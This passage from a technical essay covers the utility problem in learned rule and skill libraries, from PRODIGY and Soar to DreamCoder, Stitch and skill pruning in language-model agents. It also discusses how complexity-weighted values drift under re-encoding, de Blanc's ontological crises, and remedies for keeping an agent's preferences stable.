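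PRODIGY couldn't reliably predict which rules would help. It estimated a new rule's usefulness from the example that had produced it. In one set of problems, 69 rules passed this test, but only 19 proved useful when Minton measured their effects. According to Kennedy and De Jong, PRODIGY and other learning systems of the period could begin to slow down after only 9, 20, 52 or 100 problems.

Learned rules can slow an agent down because a single rule takes a lot of computation to test, as Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks* (1990), or because there are too many rules. Programmers made great progress on the second problem in the 1990s by sharing tests between rules and skipping irrelevant ones. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* reports that such methods made it possible to learn over a million rules.

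Faster testing doesn't remove every source of delay. In *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, Finkelstein and Markovitch study macros, which are stored sequences of actions that a planner can use as single actions. Each macro gives the planner another option to consider at every step, so having many of them can greatly slow its search even if looking them up takes no time.

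Kennedy and De Jong examined how much learned knowledge gets used in Soar, a problem-solving system that creates a new rule whenever it resolves an impasse and normally keeps the rule forever. Soar used only 756 of its 1,373 learned rules at least once in a series of physics problems, and 2,591 of 4,437 in a simulated tank battle. They then removed any learned rule that had gone unused for 5,000 decision cycles of the tank simulation. Over ten runs, this significantly reduced the total time Soar took. Soar could still solve the same problems because its original knowledge was left in place.

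They also found that a library can stop growing by itself. With four blocks, there are 5,329 possible stacking problems, but Soar stopped learning after at most 76 random ones because its rules were general enough to cover the rest. In an earlier experiment by Doorenbos, Soar worked on 6,550 message-routing problems without repeats and learned nearly 114,000 rules at a fairly constant rate. So an agent that keeps meeting new situations can't count on its library to stop growing.

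Pruning is also harder than scoring each rule separately. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) defines a rule's usefulness relative to the planner that receives it. For example, if two rules save the same 10 milliseconds in the same situations, adding the second saves nothing once the planner has the first. An agent that removed both because each seemed redundant would lose the saving. The same is true of two concepts that shorten the same descriptions.

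### Libraries built by compression

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a program that learns to write other programs, shows how much a good library can help. It starts with a set of tasks and a basic programming language. It solves what it can, then looks for parts its solutions share and adds them to the language. It chooses the additions that most reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions rewritten with it, as in the two-part code above. It also trains a neural network to guide its next round of search.

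Programs may share parts that are hard to see. One early program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. They don't look much alike in the basic language, but both apply an operation to each item. DreamCoder searches about 10^14 ways of rewriting such programs to find the shared part, which programmers call "map". Listing every rewriting would take centuries, so DreamCoder stores them all in a compact structure of about a million nodes, which it can compute in minutes.

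To test the effect on text editing, Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 tasks, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", and tested it on 108 problems from a programming competition. Given ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% afterwards, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. On tasks with lists of numbers, it learned about 20 routines, which let it sort a list with five function calls instead of 32 in the original language. Finding the longer version by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

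To check whether some of this gain came from merely storing solutions, Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with versions that added whole solutions to the library without compressing them. DreamCoder solved more of the unseen tasks in every domain. It also built new concepts from earlier ones. Starting from arithmetic and basic list operations, it learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, partly by finding a general inverse-square rule that covers both gravity and electric force.

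A larger library can still slow a search, because it adds functions to consider at each step. Ellis and colleagues explain that the difficulty of a search is roughly breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of likely functions at each step and depth is the number of steps. With ten functions, a 32-step program takes about 10^32 attempts. If adding 20 concepts cuts the program to five steps, it takes 30^5, or about 24 million. But a program that takes five steps with either library needs 243 times as many attempts with the larger one. DreamCoder's neural network reduces the breadth by making most functions unlikely at any given step.

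Stitch, a later system, finds shared concepts more directly. In *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022), the best concept is the one that makes a collection of programs shortest when they are rewritten to use it. Stitch starts with a blank pattern and fills it in piece by piece, which might produce "3 plus the product of two unknowns". It abandons a pattern when no completion of it could beat the best one found so far. According to *AbstractBeam* (2024), Stitch favours patterns with a high product of length and frequency, and it gives up some compression for speed. On that measure, a pattern of five symbols that occurs eight times scores 40, while a pattern of 12 symbols that occurs three times scores 36.

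### Pruning the skills of language-model agents

Agents built on language models face the utility problem again. Many save skills, which are written instructions or code they can add to a later prompt. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the agent sees a catalogue of its skills at the start of each task, so every redundant skill gives it more to read. The system merges overlapping skills and can remove those that keep failing or go unused.

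The simplest test for whether to keep a skill is how recently the agent used it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) evaluates a rule that deletes a skill if it goes unused for five iterations in a row. It also merges a new skill with an old one if their numerical representations are similar enough, and promotes some skills to standing rules that appear in every prompt. A limit of five iterations keeps the library small, but it would soon delete instructions for a rare emergency.

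Frequent use doesn't prove that a skill is good, either. *HyperSkill* (2026) warns that an agent can be misled by poor knowledge that it keeps retrieving, so it deletes an item only after the item has been retrieved often enough to judge its quality. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes a skill as harmful only when an optimistic estimate of its usefulness falls below zero. For example, if a skill seems to lower the agent's score by 0.1 with a margin of error of 0.3, it might still help, so the agent keeps it. If further trials reduce the margin to 0.05 and the estimate stays the same, the agent removes the skill.

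A strict size limit can undo this caution. When the library overflows, the agent must remove the lowest-ranked skill, even if it has tried that skill only once and was unlucky. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a soft limit. *Selm* (2026) keeps a strict limit but accepts a change to the library only if it improves results on separate validation tasks. It also stops a retired skill from returning under the same name. *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL* (2026) protects untested skills by giving rarely retrieved skills a bonus when the agent chooses what to retrieve, so that the agent tries them more often.

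Removing one item can damage others that depend on it. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) repairs or discards any skill that relied on a pruned part. Similarly, dropping the concept "parent" from the logic program would leave "grandparent" undefined.

All these tests rely on past tasks. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) propose judging a library by how many different libraries the agent could reliably turn it into, because the next task may be unlike the earlier ones. Their example is an agent that learns to play melodies. A routine for playing a chord one note at a time is easy to combine with others. A huge program that can produce any melody is less useful because small changes to it have unpredictable effects. Under this proposal, an agent can use more memory now to reduce computation later.

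### A new word can change a choice

A complexity weight makes an agent's values depend on its library, so pruning the library can change those values as well as the agent's efficiency and competence. In the earlier case, the 40-bit definition made ten descriptions 6 bits shorter. Each of those ten outcomes now has 2^6 = 64 times as much weight, although the outcomes themselves haven't changed.

Suppose X is one of the ten outcomes that involve the concept and Y is an outcome that doesn't. Both have a utility of 10, and an agent using the multiplied rule can bring about either with certainty. On Tuesday the agent adds the concept to its library. On Wednesday it drops the concept because it no longer needs most of the descriptions that used it.

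| Day | L(X) | L(Y) | Ratio of weights | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 46 | 43 | Y has 8 times X's weight | Y |
| Tuesday | 40 | 43 | X has 8 times Y's weight | X |
| Wednesday | 46 | 43 | Y has 8 times X's weight | Y |

If the agent must pay a small fee to switch between the outcomes, it pays on Tuesday to replace Y with X and again on Wednesday to get Y back, even though it learned nothing about either outcome in between.

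An agent that foresees the switch has a reason not to learn the concept, because by Monday's weights X is worth only an eighth as much as Y. It would refuse to adopt the concept unless doing so helped enough elsewhere to make up for losing seven eighths of Y's weighted value. If the agent instead scores itself with whatever code it has at the time, it has an incentive to do the opposite and invent words for outcomes it already has.

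Pruning can also make an agent careless. Suppose the robot's definition of "gas leak" takes 40 bits and saves 6 bits in each of three descriptions. It saves only 18 bits in total, so under MDL the robot should drop it. The descriptions of the three outcomes with gas leaks then get 6 bits longer, and the robot cares a sixty-fourth as much about preventing them. Concepts for rare disasters are especially likely to be dropped, because few descriptions use them.

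Exact Kolmogorov complexity would avoid these shifts. The shortest program for an outcome can already include any definition that helps, so K(x) stays the same whatever the agent learns. The shifts occur because the agent instead uses a computable length that depends on its current library of definitions.

Changing the library is easier to justify when the weights are beliefs. DreamCoder's library also acts as a prior, because programs shorter in its language start out more probable. If many solved tasks share a part, it is reasonable to expect it in future tasks too. But finding that ten outcomes share a part gives the agent no reason to think those outcomes are better.

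### When the agent replaces its picture of the world

A related problem arises even without complexity weights. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose utility function refers to the states of its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent adopts a better model, its utility function may no longer apply. For example, a designer might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it can't tell which states of the new model satisfy the goal.

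AIXI avoids the crisis because its set of possible percepts, which include its reward, doesn't change. But a reward signal is only a proxy for what designers want, so de Blanc tries to translate the utility function instead.

De Blanc's method maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and also constructs a map in the other direction. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities under its distribution. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. The agent can translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back and get nearly the right answer. The two models should also predict similar observations. He measures the errors by divergence and looks for the maps with the smallest total error.

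He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the method matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle place corresponds about equally to the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other place 0, as one would hope.

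The example is easy because the goal is at one end. Suppose instead that the old third place was worth 10 and the others nothing. The new middle place would then be worth about 5, which may or may not be what the designer wanted. If the agent later returned to the four-place model and translated its utilities back, the third place would be worth about 8.6 and the second about 1.3. Repeated translation can gradually weaken an agent's preferences. After a second round trip, the gap between these two places would have shrunk from the original 10 to about 5.2.

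Unlike an ontological crisis, re-encoding changes only the weights of outcomes. When the robot adds a word for "burst pipe", every outcome in the new code corresponds exactly to one in the old code, and its utility is as well defined as before. In practice, re-encoding and an ontological crisis can happen together, because an agent often invents new words when it discovers new kinds of things.

### Ways to keep the weights steady

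The agent could freeze its original code and use it only for valuation, while using a growing library to plan and remember. On Tuesday it would describe X with the new concept but still calculate X's weight from the original 46 bits, so it would stick with Y.

An agent can quickly find a description's length in the original code if the lengths of its parts add up. It can store each concept's original length beside its definition, then add the stored lengths. Suppose the first of 30 concepts is two copies of a single symbol, and each later concept is two copies of the one before. Writing out the last concept in full would take about a billion symbols, but finding its length takes only 30 additions.

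But an agent with a frozen code can never correct the arbitrary features of its first language. If the code were frozen in 1900, it would have no short word for antibiotics, so the agent would give less weight to outcomes that involve them, even after antibiotics became familiar. A frozen code also can't describe an outcome that the agent's original model of the world leaves out, so it fails in an ontological crisis.

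Another remedy is to count the length of a definition toward the description of each outcome that uses it. X would then take 80 bits with the concept (40 for the definition and 40 for the rest) and 46 without it. The agent would use the shorter description, so X's weight would stay the same. Adding the definition's 40 bits to every outcome would not work, because all the weights would shrink by the same factor and the ten outcomes would still gain a factor of 64 relative to the rest.

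Under this rule, a concept affects an outcome's weight only if it saves more than 40 bits within that one outcome, which can happen when the outcome contains repetition. If a street has ten identical houses and the concept saves 6 bits on each, the description becomes 20 bits shorter and the street's weight rises by a factor of about a million. The agent's preferences therefore change when it notices the repetition, even though the street is the same. Counting definitions toward the description length brings L closer to K, but L can still change as the agent notices new patterns.

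The agent could also translate its old weights, much as de Blanc translates utilities. When it only re-encodes its outcomes, each outcome keeps its weight. When it learns to distinguish two versions of an old outcome, each version should get the full old weight. The probabilities of the two versions add up to the old probability, so halving the weight would halve how much the agent cares about the old outcome.

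If a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another, the agent should translate their weighted utilities rather than translating weights and utilities separately. Suppose one old state has a weight of 1/4 and a utility of 4, and the other has a weight of 1/16 and a utility of 16. Both have a weighted utility of 1, so a new state halfway between them should too. Averaging the weights and utilities separately gives a weight of about 0.156 and a utility of 10, which multiply to about 1.56.

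An agent that translates only the products carries an ordinary utility function from one model to the next. Description length affected that function only when the designer first set it up. The translation is also uncertain, because De Blanc's search found several pairs of maps that no small change could improve. Two agents that start with the same values and adopt the same new model might therefore end up with different preferences. De Blanc also says his method would take too much computation for large models.

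The remaining option, which I think is the best of the four, is to leave complexity out of utility and use it only to organise knowledge. X and Y are then equally good on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the agent can add or drop a concept without changing what it wants. It still needs a way to translate its utilities when it adopts a new model of the world. The agent in de Blanc's corridor faced this problem even though it had no complexity weights.

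The library can still influence decisions through what the agent believes and notices. Evidence can correct the beliefs, but a robot that has dropped its concept of a gas leak may fail to consider the possibility. An agent should therefore judge a concept by its effect on decisions as well as by the bits it saves. Suppose the definition of a gas leak takes more bits than it saves, and keeping the concept costs $1 a year in memory and computing time. If the concept also gives the robot a one in 10,000 chance each year of preventing $1 million in damage, it is worth $100 a year on average, so the robot should keep it.
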